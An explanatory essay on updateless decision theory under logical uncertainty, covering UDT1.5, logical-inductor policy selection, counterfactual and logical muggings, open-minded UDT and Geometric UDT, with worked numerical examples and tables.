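The relative lengths of proofs matter more than their absolute lengths, because in a complicated problem all the relevant proofs may be long. Giving each proof a fixed probability based on its length would therefore not work. Suppose each extra step halves a proof's weight, and that the proof that an action yields one payoff takes 200 steps, while the proof that it yields a different payoff takes 210. The first proof then has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the second, or about 99.9% of the total. If both proofs were a million steps longer, the percentages would be the same.

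We can also describe these weights as ordinary conditional probabilities. For a given action a, we generate proofs at random, with shorter ones more likely, and keep only the valid proofs of statements of the form "if the agent does a, its utility is u". The probability of a utility u, given a, is the share of these proofs that name u. If the theory is consistent, the true payoff has probability 1 for the action the agent actually takes.

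The construction does not require a consistent theory. It works for both arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and arithmetic plus "the digit is odd", one of which is inconsistent. The inconsistent theory proves every possible payoff for every action, but most of the absurd proofs require first computing the true digit, so they are long and random sampling rarely produces them.

### The algorithm called UDT1.5

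Slepnev and Christiano combined this prior with the choice among programs. They called the result UDT1.5, and it works as follows.

1. The agent starts with a program U that describes its situation and returns a utility, and with a weighted list of theories, some of them possibly inconsistent.
2. It considers many programs B that it could run next.
3. For each B, it draws theories according to their weights and samples valid proofs from them. It keeps the proofs of statements of the form "if the agent runs B, then U returns u".
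4. The share of these proofs that name a given u is its probability of receiving u if it runs B. The agent multiplies each u by its probability and adds the results to get the expected utility of B.
5. It runs the program with approximately the highest expected utility and returns whatever that program returns.

The agent passes anything it has observed, such as which offer it has received, to B. One program can therefore compute the digit when the offer comes from a bookmaker and pay when it comes from Omega. This feature comes from the corrected version of UDT, which compares whole policies.

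The idea of choosing a program comes from UDT2, an unfinished proposal by Wei Dai in which the agent also chooses how long to think before it switches to the new program. Dai had in mind a Prisoner's Dilemma between a slow agent and a much faster one. The fast agent may learn the slow agent's move by simulating it, and then defect because that move no longer seems to depend on anything the fast agent does. Dai's solution was for both agents to switch early to a program that cooperates only if the other agent has done the same before a deadline. If the fast agent then simulates the slow one, it learns that it has to switch in time to get cooperation.

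UDT1.5 leaves out the choice of timing. In the straight bet, a program that performs the computation is charged 10 cents, but the agent's own search through programs is free.

According to the workshop notes, UDT1.5 solves both problems "given a suitable prior", but the notes contain no proof and no method for finding such a prior. Someone has to decide which false statements go into the list of theories and how much weight each receives. Sampling can reach any desired precision with finitely many samples, but the number needed may be impractically large. If each step halves a proof's weight, finding a particular 200-step proof might take about 2^200 attempts.

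Step 4 has a further problem if applied literally, because pooling proofs from all the theories lets the length of the proofs change the theories' weights. In the mugging, the theory in which the digit is even proves that paying loses $100. The theory in which it is odd proves that paying earns $10,000, but this proof may be longer because it has to cover Omega's prediction. If it is 10 steps longer and each extra step halves the weight, the $10,000 gets a probability of about 0.1% instead of one half. Paying then has an expected value of about −$90, so the agent refuses. The agent could avoid this by calculating expected utility separately within each theory and then averaging the results using the original weights.

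The algorithm also relies on the assumption that short proofs give sensible answers about actions the agent doesn't take. The later counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture casts doubt on that assumption. In 2019, *Embedded Agency* still listed combining UDT with uncertainty about logic as an open problem.

### Running a logical inductor briefly

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Abram Demski proposed taking the starting credences from a reasoner that hasn't had time to find the answer, instead of designing a set of false theories. Demski uses the logical inductor of Garrabrant and colleagues, which improves its probabilities as it runs.

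The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses its early probabilities to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities and returns an action. The agent then runs the inductor for much longer and gives the resulting probabilities to the policy.

Suppose the agent chooses its policy after 1,000 steps, computing the digit takes a million steps, and the inductor runs for ten million steps. After 1,000 steps, the inductor's credence in each answer is, with luck, near one half. For the straight bet, the agent chooses the policy "accept if the later inductor is confident that the digit is even". For the mugging, it chooses "pay, whatever the later inductor finds". These are the same answers that UDT1.5 gives.

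Christiano commented that the proposal seemed very close to UDT2. Demski replied that, unlike UDT2, it has a precise definition, and that it is mostly updateless, to a degree that depends on the length of the early run.

The agent also has to learn what each policy leads to. Demski has it occasionally try a policy at random, in a way the early inductor can't predict, because otherwise it could keep a false belief about a policy it never uses. The list of policies must also grow slowly, because if the agent compares too many at once, the one that looks best may be the one whose value the inductor overestimates most.

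The random trials create a problem called Troll Bridge. A troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as part of a random trial. Crossing for any other reason would be safe, but the agent only sees crossings that end badly. Demski sketches an argument that even an agent that starts with the right belief will eventually prove that it shouldn't cross. He had not checked every step but was fairly sure of the conclusion. Shortening the early run only delays that outcome.

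In logical muggings, the agent ends up paying as long as the coin is too hard for the inductor to settle during the early run. If the inductor can settle it in that time, the agent sees that paying loses $100 and refuses. With a shorter early run, the agent would also pay on easier coins, but it would choose its policy using cruder beliefs.

The agent can also refuse to pay if its inductor runs too briefly. Paying is worthwhile only if the agent's credence in the answer that brings the reward is above about 1%. An inductor that has barely started may give that answer an arbitrary credence, such as 0.5%, at which paying has an expected value of about −$50. Such arbitrary credences might lead the agent to do almost anything in other decisions.

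Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" and has no principled way to choose the length of the early run. Richard Ngo suggested adding a stage, in which an even earlier inductor chooses how to use the early one. Soto replied that extra stages better protect the agent from learning something too soon, but also give more influence to very early, very poor beliefs. He thinks no general method can find the right moment, because judging whether the agent has learned too little or too much requires already knowing what it should learn. He thinks the useful question is which settings work well for the problems that people and other real agents tend to meet.

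A similar need arises in *Operationalizing FDT*, a later post on functional decision theory, where an agent has to treat known facts as unknown to work out which mathematical facts influence which others. The post suggests that the agent could return to a past state or erase some of its logical arguments, but does not specify how.

### Two kinds of gain from choosing early

How much the early beliefs matter depends on the problem. In *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018), Demski distinguishes between cases where the agent that follows the early policy benefits from it and cases where only a different possible agent benefits.

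The first kind includes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. The agent can simulate the predictor to find out whether the opaque box is full. If it then treats the contents as settled, it takes both boxes. The predictor can't follow the simulation, but it can foresee this general way of reasoning, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that decides to take one box before it runs the simulation gets $1,000,000. Demski calls such cases *all-upside*, because the early choice leaves the agent better off in the situation it actually faces.

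Counterfactual mugging is *mixed-upside* because the agent that pays loses $100, while the gain goes to a possible self it no longer believes in. Whether paying is a good policy depends on the starting credences. Demski therefore suggests that an agent may need two mechanisms, one with firm guarantees for all-upside cases and a rougher one for the rest.

A commenter on the post objected that studying partly updateless theories is a waste of time, since an agent that could change itself would soon abandon them. Demski replied that it isn't clear what being updateless about logic should mean. The agent should know too little to work out the coin's outcome but enough to understand the offer, and there is no obvious way to decide how much it should know.

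In Demski's example, the mugging depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. Suppose the number is close to 10^100, where about one number in 230 is prime. Omega asks for $100 because the number is not prime, and would have paid $10,000 if it had been. The agent can run some quick checks before it chooses a policy.

| What the agent knows when it chooses | Credence in "prime" | Value of paying |
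|---|---|---|
| Only the size of the number | 0.43% | −$56 |
| The number is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| It is also not a multiple of 3 | 1.30% | $32 |
| It is also not a multiple of 5 | 1.63% | $64 |
| The result of a full test, which shows that it is not prime | 0% | −$100 |

The agent refuses in the first two rows, pays in the next two, and refuses again in the last. Each credence is reasonable given what the agent knows at that stage, and the problem doesn't specify which row the agent should use.

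### Does the agent know that the coin is hard?

The same commenter tried to make the mugging precise by using proofs instead of probabilities. The agent can search only through short proofs, while the predictor can search through medium-length ones, which are long enough to simulate the agent. Determining the coin's outcome takes a long proof. If the coin comes out one way, the agent can pay $100. If it comes out the other way, the predictor searches for a medium-length proof of "if the coin had called for payment, the agent would have paid" and gives the agent $10,000 if it finds one.

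The agent looks for short proofs about what it would get in each of the two cases and picks the action with the highest total. It can prove that paying brings $10,000 in one case and costs $100 in the other, a total of $9,900. It would refuse only if it could prove a higher total for refusing. That would require the predictor to have a medium proof that the agent would pay, even though it refuses. Combining that proof with a simulation of the agent would give a medium proof of how the coin came out. By assumption no such proof exists, so the agent pays.

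The commenter was not satisfied with this result. We know the coin is hard because we set up the problem, but the agent doesn't. As far as it can prove, a medium proof might settle the coin, in which case the predictor would reward every agent, including those that refuse to pay. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

Demski's reply was that a logical inductor doesn't need a proof that the coin is hard. It can judge this from experience with similar questions, and give some probability to being wrong. The amount of confidence required is small. If the agent's credence is e that the predictor can settle the coin and will reward everyone, paying is better than refusing by

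0.5 × (1 − e) × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 − $5,000 × e,

which is positive whenever e is below 0.99.

The commenter agreed that this might work. If it did, the agent could use the inductor for a short, fixed time to choose a successor program, and then run it. The successor would compute the digit for a straight bet and pay in a mugging. Demski answered that the choice could still be terrible if the inductor had not run for long enough.

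### Learning and keeping commitments

Soto described the general form of this trade-off in 2024. Each mathematical fact an agent might learn, such as a digit of pi or a theorem it hasn't yet proved, can help it in some situations. But if the agent lets its actions depend on that fact, it may lose the benefits of acting as its other possible selves would want.

Soto argues that an agent wouldn't solve the problem by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on what the agent had learned. If it didn't, the agent would be updateless about those facts.

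An updateless agent can still learn the digit, as long as it decides beforehand how its actions will depend on the result. In Soto's example, an agent expects a quiz show host to ask about a digit of pi. It can commit to computing the digit for the host and ignoring it everywhere else. Similarly, UDT1.5 computes the digit when a bookmaker offers a bet and ignores it when Omega asks for payment.

That works because the agent knows exactly which offers to prepare for. Real agents usually don't know what situations they will face or how a given fact might matter in them, yet they have to decide in advance where to let their actions depend on what they learn. According to Soto, no rule can make that decision correctly for every set of starting beliefs.

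### Learning from a sequence of muggings

An agent could judge its strategies over a long series of offers instead of choosing how long to think before a single offer. Two proposals based on logical inductors do this, but they give different results in the mugging.

*Asymptotic decision theory* dates from 2016. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes an agent with a finite list of strategies and a finite list of models of its environment. Each model assigns a payoff to any given strategy. In every round, the agent takes these steps.

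1. It discards the models that wrongly predict its own payoff.
2. For each remaining model, it asks the inductor how much it could expect to earn by doing what is best according to that model.
3. It picks the model that promises the most and acts on it.

If a model promises too much, the agent's disappointing results make the model more likely to fail the first step in later rounds.

Demski's alternative, in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions*, also uses a finite list of strategies. In each round, the agent calculates the average payoff each strategy would have earned over all rounds so far. It switches to the strategy with the highest average only if that average exceeds its current strategy's by more than a fixed margin.

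Suppose each round is a logical mugging on the next decimal digit of pi, and Omega again asks for money on even digits. The first ten decimals are 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3 and 5, of which three are even. A strategy of always paying would have earned

(7 × $10,000 − 3 × $100) / 10 = $6,970

per round, and a strategy of refusing would have earned nothing.

The eleventh decimal is 8, and the agent knows this. Under asymptotic decision theory, it considers only the expected payoff of the current round. Paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. Under Demski's rule, it compares $6,970 with $0 and pays. If half of all later digits are even, the average payoff from paying will approach $4,950.

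The averaging rule also handles straight bets. On a series of the $1 bets from the start of this section, "accept every time" would average about 50 cents and "compute first" about 90 cents. The agent will end up computing as long as its list includes "compute first" and its margin is less than 40 cents. In a comment, Demski compares the method to pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing. The agent doesn't pretend to be ignorant of any particular digit.

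### What the two rules can guarantee

Demski proves that an agent using the averaging rule earns a long-run average payoff at least equal to that of the best strategy on its list, less the margin, if two conditions hold. Each strategy's average payoff must approach a limit, and any two strategies that act alike from some round onward must have the same limit, so that early mistakes don't affect the long-run average.

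The proof uses the fact that every strategy's average eventually stays within a band narrower than half the margin. If the agent switches after that, it picks the strategy with the highest average at the time, and no rival can later get ahead of that strategy by more than the margin. The agent therefore switches at most once more. After that it acts like one fixed strategy, and by the second condition it earns that strategy's long-run average.

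The result doesn't establish how soon this happens. It also fails if a single early decision affects every later round. The agent ignores such lasting effects when it compares strategies, so it could make a permanent mistake.

Asymptotic decision theory has weaker support. Its original paper claimed that picking the best strategy according to a model does at least as well as any strategy on the list. The improved write-up gives a counterexample in which the agent must make the same move as an opponent whose probabilities always match its own. Always choosing the first move earns 1, and so does always choosing the second. The theory's original rule divides its probability between strategies that look equally good, so the agent and its opponent each mix the two moves evenly and match only half the time.

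The write-up proposes a narrower claim for the full theory, limited to environments where the agent wouldn't do better by optimising for some other environment. It gives no proof and notes a suspicion that the claim is false as stated. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* later proved a version of the claim with a stricter test for models and some additional conditions.

The limit on the number of models matters too. With an infinite list, an agent might keep pressing a button that gives it an electric shock every time. In one model the shocks stop after the first press, in another they stop after the second, and so on. Each shock rules out some of these models, but there is always another in which the next press gives no shock, so the agent presses again.

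Both proposals assume some account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* had identified two problems with theories of this kind: an agent can't observe the results of actions it doesn't take, and it isn't updateless about its computations. Demski assumes a solution to the first and asks whether it would also solve the second. The averaging rule relies on a given system of reasoning to determine what each strategy would have earned. Asymptotic decision theory chooses among given models and can reject some, but it tests them only on the agent's own payoff. In 2021, in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski described the general problem of counterfactuals as mostly settled, provided that some remaining mathematics worked out.

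### Who chooses the sequence?

The averaging rule needs a sequence of decisions, and changing the sequence can reverse its recommendation. Suppose the sequence contains only the muggings where the digit is even. Among the first ten decimals, these are the second, sixth and seventh. Always paying would have lost $100 in each, so the agent refuses at the eleventh decimal, even though the offer itself and the way Omega makes its prediction are unchanged.

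If Omega approached the agent only on even digits, refusing would be correct. But the agent's list might contain only even digits although the agent has been told that Omega ignores the digit when choosing its offers. Demski compares the choice of sequence to the choice of a prior in UDT, since each determines the range of possibilities the agent prepares for. Without other information, he suggests choosing the broader sequence, which here includes the odd digits. He hopes for a sequence that would suit every problem, but doesn't expect anyone to find one.

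## Whether the starting credences may be revised or shared out

An agent that follows Demski's averaging rule pays in a series of muggings on different digits, because about half of the digits bring the reward. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) considers a series in which the digit never changes. Omega asks for $100 every week, forever, because the same digit of pi is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for each week in which it predicted that the agent would pay.

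UDT pays every week. Under the starting credences, each payment is a logical mugging worth $4,950, so paying in n weeks is worth n × $4,950, and stopping never raises the total. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments, that its utility is linear in money, and that it discounts later money slightly so that the sum over infinitely many weeks is finite. After two years the agent has paid $10,400 for a reward it knows isn't coming.

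Demski starts with a coin and then switches to a digit of pi. He suspects that many readers who would be willing to pay for the first few weeks will feel foolish by the hundredth, and that a digit will make them more uneasy. One reason is that an agent keeps learning mathematics even when it has nothing more to learn about a coin that has landed. A commenter imagines an agent that would have computed the digit on its own after 1,000 days, and so would have refused to pay if Omega had first appeared on day 1,001. The commenter wonders whether the agent should stop paying on the day it would have found the answer anyway. Another reader would pay every time for a coin but leans toward never paying for a digit, because a different digit might conflict with other things we observe.

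Some readers of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* thought the repetition changed nothing. One compared the repeated muggings to a single mugging with a recurring payment, and another was willing to pay for fifty years. At Demski's weekly rate, that would cost $260,000 if the digit is even and bring in $26 million if it is odd. Demski came to agree that the example persuades only people who already share his intuition.

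### Lizard World

He thinks a different example makes the point better. In it, the agent's prior gives a 50% chance to living in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they greatly reward any agent whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do, apart from how it responds to the lizards' own offer. The agent actually lives on Earth, where Omega offers it a counterfactual mugging.

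Let e be the starting credence in Lizard World and R the lizards' reward. A policy of paying Omega is worth (1 − e) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth e × R. A UDT agent therefore refuses if R is above $4,950 when e is one half, or above about $4.95 billion when e is one in a million.

The arithmetic is the same as for No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. In Lizard World, the agent may also have lived on Earth for decades without seeing a lizard. An updateful agent would have dismissed the lizards long ago, but an updateless one still gives them the same weight as on its first day.

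When people say that UDT pays in a counterfactual mugging, they assume that its prior contains nothing else that bears on the choice. Demski doubts that this could be true of a realistic agent, which has to learn what problem it faces and so needs a broad prior. One example is the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some weight to every world a computer program could generate. A prior that broad will include many strange worlds whose inhabitants reward or punish the agent for what it does on Earth.

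A commenter objected that updateful agents have this problem too, since they might believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski replied that an updateful agent can at least lose that belief as evidence comes in. Another commenter pointed out that the lizards change the agent's behaviour only if they outweigh the anti-lizards, who reward the opposite. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he still doubts that everything cancels out. He expects that an agent with a broad prior would often respond more to imaginary worlds than to what it knows about its own.

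### Using credences from some time ago

One remedy is to let the agent update its prior on evidence after a delay. Under a condition Demski calls *Eventual Learning*, an agent at time t applies UDT with the credences it had at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit.

For example, an agent in week t might use its credences from week t/10. If it proves in week 1 that Omega's digit is even, it pays for nine weeks and refuses from the tenth. If Omega uses a new digit each week, the agent keeps paying, because in week 100 it uses its credences from week 10, when it hadn't yet computed the current digit. The lizards also lose their influence eventually.

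But by the agent's starting credences, each refusal gives up $4,950, so it would rather commit at the outset to paying forever. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show what UDT lacks and doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy it. He also considers keeping UDT and choosing a prior under which such long-running offers don't arise, but he admits that nothing in reality rules them out.

One commenter repeated the objection that no general rule separates safe updates from unsafe ones. Demski answered that an agent facing many offers could accept some and refuse others, gaining part of the benefit without sacrificing too much in any one world. A later review of the post would have the agent keep its prior about physical facts but update on logical ones. Under this rule, as under the earlier proposal to update only on computations, the agent would keep paying forever when the bet was on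 a coin, but when it was on a digit, it would stop as soon as it computed the digit.

### What an open-minded agent may change

In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin ask what an agent should do when it discovers that its prior left something out. Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice plays against a predictor that foresees her policy and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare.

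At first Alice assumes that the predictor will make its best response to her policy. If her policy is always to dare, the predictor will swerve and she will get 0. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor dares, it will dare and she will get −1. She therefore commits to daring, but the predictor dares too. She realizes only then that some predictors are "crazy" and dare whatever they foresee.

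A *closed-minded* agent ignores the new idea, dares and crashes. An *open-minded* agent asks what credence c it should have given at the start to the predictor being crazy, then follows the policy that was best given that credence. Always daring is worth −10c, and swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, so an open-minded Alice swerves if c is above one tenth. If she thinks she should have treated the two types as equally likely, c is one half, so always daring is worth −5 and she swerves.

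She must not treat the predictor's move as evidence about its type. A normal predictor would have swerved against her original policy, so updating on the move by Bayes' rule would make her certain that this one is crazy, and she would swerve whatever c was. If she decides that c should have been 0.05, she compares −0.5 with −1, dares and crashes.

Clifton, commenting as JesseClifton on Demski's post, lists reflection on the principles for setting priors as another permitted change. This helps with Lizard World. The agent may not lower its credence in the lizards on the grounds that it has never met any, but it may do so if it concludes that nobody should have given them a credence of one half to begin with. It needs principles for setting priors to reach that conclusion. Macé and colleagues leave open which principles to use, and say it isn't clear that suitable ones exist for logical priors.

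Open-minded agents can be manipulated. A normal predictor that knows Alice is open-minded can dare on purpose, so that she thinks of crazy predictors and swerves, getting −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues describe a variant that keeps the old policy in such cases, but they prefer the exploitable version because Alice would have wanted to swerve if she had thought of crazy predictors from the start. A commenter objected that other agents could exploit this by making threats she hadn't imagined.

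### Does a new proof count?

Suppose an agent knew from the beginning that the digit was either even or odd, gave each answer a credence of one half, and now proves that it is even. In Pettigrew's terms, becoming aware of something adds personally possible worlds, while a proof removes them. The proof therefore looks like evidence, which an open-minded agent must set aside, so the agent keeps paying Omega every week. Macé and colleagues suggest Pettigrew's framework for extending their theory to logic, but they don't do so themselves.

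Their definition could also support the opposite answer. Under it, the agent uses the prior it *should* have had, judged by what it thinks now. If the agent can use all the mathematics it now knows to make that judgment, the prior should have given "even" a credence of 1. Paying is then worth −$100, so the agent refuses. A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* interpreted the theory this way, as removing all observations from the prior while keeping all logical knowledge, and doubted that the two could be separated.

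In a reply in the same thread, a commenter considers an agent that first hears of a statement and learns its proof at the same moment. The agent should work out what credence it would have given the statement had it known of it at the outset, and do what it would have committed to on that basis. So the agent may add the statement to its prior but may not take the proof into account. The commenter concedes that nobody knows how to assign such credences, and says this is a problem for every theory that relies on logical priors.

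Some proofs are harder to classify because the definition doesn't determine whether they correct the agent's prior or are only evidence. Demski's mugging, for example, depends on whether a number near 10^100 is prime. An agent with no idea how common primes are might start with a credence of one half, and so would pay. It then proves that only about one number in 230 of that size is prime. If the theorem shows how the agent should have set its prior, its credence falls to 0.43% and it refuses. If the theorem is only evidence, its credence stays at one half and it pays.

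### Sharing the prior between hypotheses

In his 2024 post, Demski argues that people who want to build an updateless machine may not know which prior to give it. Suppose they have narrowed the choice to two priors, and the machine could find out which one they really endorse. They would want it to learn the answer and act on it. A machine that stayed updateless about the question might do something disastrous according to the prior they endorse.

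His later proposal, *Geometric UDT* (2025), protects each candidate by treating the choice of policy as a negotiation. It uses John Nash's bargaining solution, which compares what each party gets under a deal with what it would get without one.

1. Divide the prior into hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on.
2. Find the policy that an updateful agent would follow. This is the fallback, π_b.
3. For each policy π and each hypothesis, calculate the gain over the fallback, E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b).
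4. Choose the policy for which the product of these gains is largest.

UDT adds up expected utility across hypotheses, so a big enough gain under one can make up for ruin under another. A product of gains doesn't allow that, because a gain of zero under any hypothesis makes the product zero.

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* pointed out, though, that two losses multiply to a positive number. A policy that loses 50 under one hypothesis and 40 under another has a product of 2,000, while one that gains 10 and 20 has a product of 200. The agent must therefore exclude policies that do worse than the fallback under any hypothesis. Demski's formula doesn't include this restriction, but he intends the chosen policy to do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis.

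In a variant, Demski raises each gain to the power of its hypothesis's probability, so that the result depends less on how the agent divides its prior. If we split a hypothesis into two identical halves, its gain appears twice in the plain product, which doubles its influence. In the weighted product, the two smaller powers multiply to give the original one.

### Puppies and rainbows

In Demski's example, a machine's makers value either puppies or rainbows but don't know which. Each possibility has a credence of one half. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if the makers value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The machine will discover which they value within seconds of starting.

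In the version that Demski credits to Slepnev, the makers care only about the world they are in.

| Policy | If they value rainbows | If they value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make what they value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A machine using UDT makes what its makers value, just as an updateful agent would. But people's values may extend to worlds other than their own. Demski mentions caring about patterns in the Game of Life, a mathematical system of cells that change by fixed rules, whether or not anyone runs it on a computer. Mathematics contains good descriptions of many worlds, so someone who cares about mathematical structures may care about what the machine would have done if its makers had valued something else. Demski calls such values *nosy neighbors*.

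Suppose both possible sets of values count the two worlds equally.

| Policy | If they value rainbows | If they value puppies | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 180 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Make what they value | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 100 | 90 | 95 |

UDT now always makes rainbows, even after it learns that its makers value puppies. It gets 100 by giving up everything in the case where they value puppies.

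Geometric UDT starts from the fallback, "make what they value", which is worth 95. Let x be the total amount of rainbows across the two worlds, from 0 to 2, with puppies filling the rest. The value is 100x if the makers value rainbows and 90 × (2 − x) if they value puppies. The fallback has x = 1, and changing x in either direction raises the value under one hypothesis and lowers it under the other. The fallback is therefore *efficient*, meaning that no policy does better under one hypothesis without doing worse under another, so the agent keeps it.

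With different numbers, a trade between the hypotheses would be possible. Suppose the puppy-world could hold rainbows worth 300, and the rainbow-world could hold puppies worth 270. Making what the makers *don't* value would then yield 300 under the rainbow hypothesis and 270 under the puppy hypothesis, gains of 200 and 180 over the fallback's 100 and 90. Geometric UDT makes this trade.

### Is it wrong to choose rainbows?

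A commenter thought UDT gives the right answer in the second table. If the makers care equally about both worlds whatever their values are, the machine has no reason to find out which world it is in, and it should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make.

Demski agreed that this is correct if a half-and-half mixture best describes what the makers want, but he was considering a case where they have definite values and don't know what they are. In that case, if they love puppies, filling the universe with rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe. He thought the disagreement was over whether to maximise one's own estimate of expected utility even when another option is known to be better by one's true values, whatever they turn out to be.

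Geometric UDT isn't better in that sense than always making rainbows. If the makers value rainbows, it gives them 100 instead of 200. It does guarantee that they never do worse than they would have with an updateful machine. Someone who wants protection against the worst case has a reason to choose it, but it lowers expected value by 5, and the commenter saw no reason to accept that.

Demski notes that Geometric UDT always chooses a policy that is best under some set of weights, though these may differ from the agent's honest credences. In the second table, the weights are 9/19 for rainbows and 10/19 for puppies, which make all four policies worth about 94.7.

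Demski also points out that the method has a weakness when one hypothesis values exactly what another disvalues, since any gain under one is then a loss under the other. Suppose a policy gains 10 under each of a hundred other hypotheses and changes nothing for the opposed pair. The pair's two zeros make the whole product zero, so the agent is indifferent between this policy and the fallback. A commenter asked whether a single such pair would spoil the whole method, and Demski said it would, unless he had made an error.

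We could fix that case by having the agent break ties in favour of policies that help some hypotheses and hurt none. This wouldn't work if every hypothesis had an exact opposite, because no such policy would exist. Demski suggests that the agent could then look for a policy that is efficient for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the correct one.

### Applying the rule to a digit of pi

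*Geometric UDT* doesn't analyze a logical mugging, so the figures below come from our application of its rule and are not Demski's. In the version used here, Omega asks for money if the digit is even, and predicts the agent's choice before computing the digit. An updateful agent that has computed an even digit refuses to pay, so the fallback earns nothing under any hypothesis.

Suppose the agent divides its prior into "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd". Paying gains $10,000 under "odd" and loses $100 under "even". Paying with a small probability still produces an expected loss under "even", so the agent refuses. Demski pointed out this difficulty in 2024, writing that the side that benefits from a counterfactual mugging has nothing to offer the side that pays.

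Now suppose that both hypotheses leave the digit open. One gives "even" a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4.

| Hypothesis | Gain from paying |
|---|---|
| "Even" has probability 0.6 | 0.4 × $10,000 − 0.6 × $100 = $3,940 |
| "Even" has probability 0.4 | 0.6 × $10,000 − 0.4 × $100 = $5,960 |

Both gains are positive, so the agent pays. The offer and the agent's overall credence of one half in "even" are the same as before, and only the division of the prior has changed. Weighting the gains by probability makes no difference, because paying still produces a loss under "even" when "even" is a hypothesis of its own.

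If the agent uses a single hypothesis that covers its whole prior, the product has only one factor, and the rule is the same as UDT. If every possible world is a separate hypothesis, the agent never accepts a loss in one world to gain in another. An agent that divides its prior by mathematical claims but leaves coin tosses open within each hypothesis would pay in the coin mugging and refuse in the logical one. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether to be updateless about mathematics, because the way the prior is divided already settles it.

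Demski says that his proposal also applies to uncertainty about which prior is correct, which suggests a less arbitrary division in which each candidate prior is a hypothesis. The agent in the earlier example once had a credence of 0.02 that 7 × 8 is 54. If one candidate prior contains that mistake and another assigns probability 1 to 56, paying Omega has an expected gain of $102 under the first and a loss of $100 under the second, so the agent refuses. For the millionth digit of pi, every candidate might assign each answer a probability of about one half, in which case the agent pays.

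However, the agent refuses if even one candidate gives "odd" a credence below 1/101. A broad prior is likely to include such a candidate, since a short program computes all the digits of pi.

The verdict also changes if always paying benefits the agent under both answers. In the symmetric mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the digit turns out, and an agent that always pays gains $9,900 under each answer. It therefore still pays when its hypotheses are "even" and "odd".

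### Choosing the fallback

In a rough 2024 calculation, Demski found that bargaining could lead an agent to pay some of the time. The agent has $500, and Omega will visit five times about the same coin toss. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth under each of the two outcomes.

| Times the agent pays | Final wealth if the coin brings the reward | Final wealth if it doesn't | Product |
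|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

Paying twice is best when the fallback is $0, meaning that the agent would end up with nothing on either outcome without a deal. Under the 2025 rule, the fallback is to refuse every time and keep the $500. Even one payment then causes a loss on the outcome without the reward, so the agent never pays.

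The updateful fallback has advantages on a straight bet. With no time to compute, an updateful agent with a credence of one half buys a $1 ticket on "even" for 40 cents. Compared with buying, refusing would lose 60 cents under "even" and save 40 cents under "odd", so Geometric UDT with those two hypotheses also buys, as does UDT.

The updateful fallback works badly against the lizards. An agent whose hypotheses are "Earth" and "Lizard World" starts from a policy of refusing Omega, which already earns the lizards' reward. Paying would gain $4,950 under "Earth" but lose that reward under "Lizard World", so the agent refuses however unlikely the lizards are, whereas UDT would ignore them if their probability and reward were small enough. If the lizards instead rewarded people for burning money on Earth, the fallback would protect the agent, because burning money is a loss under "Earth".

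An updateful fallback can also preserve a mistake. Demski suggests updateful EDT as one possible fallback, but an agent following it risks $1,000 to win $1 in Christiano's calculator bet on X. Refusing would cost the N copies $0.99N in total if X is true and save them $10N if it is false. If the two hypotheses are that X is true and that X is false, a Geometric UDT agent with this fallback still takes the bet. If each hypothesis instead gives X a probability of one half, refusing gains about $4.5N under every hypothesis, so the agent refuses.
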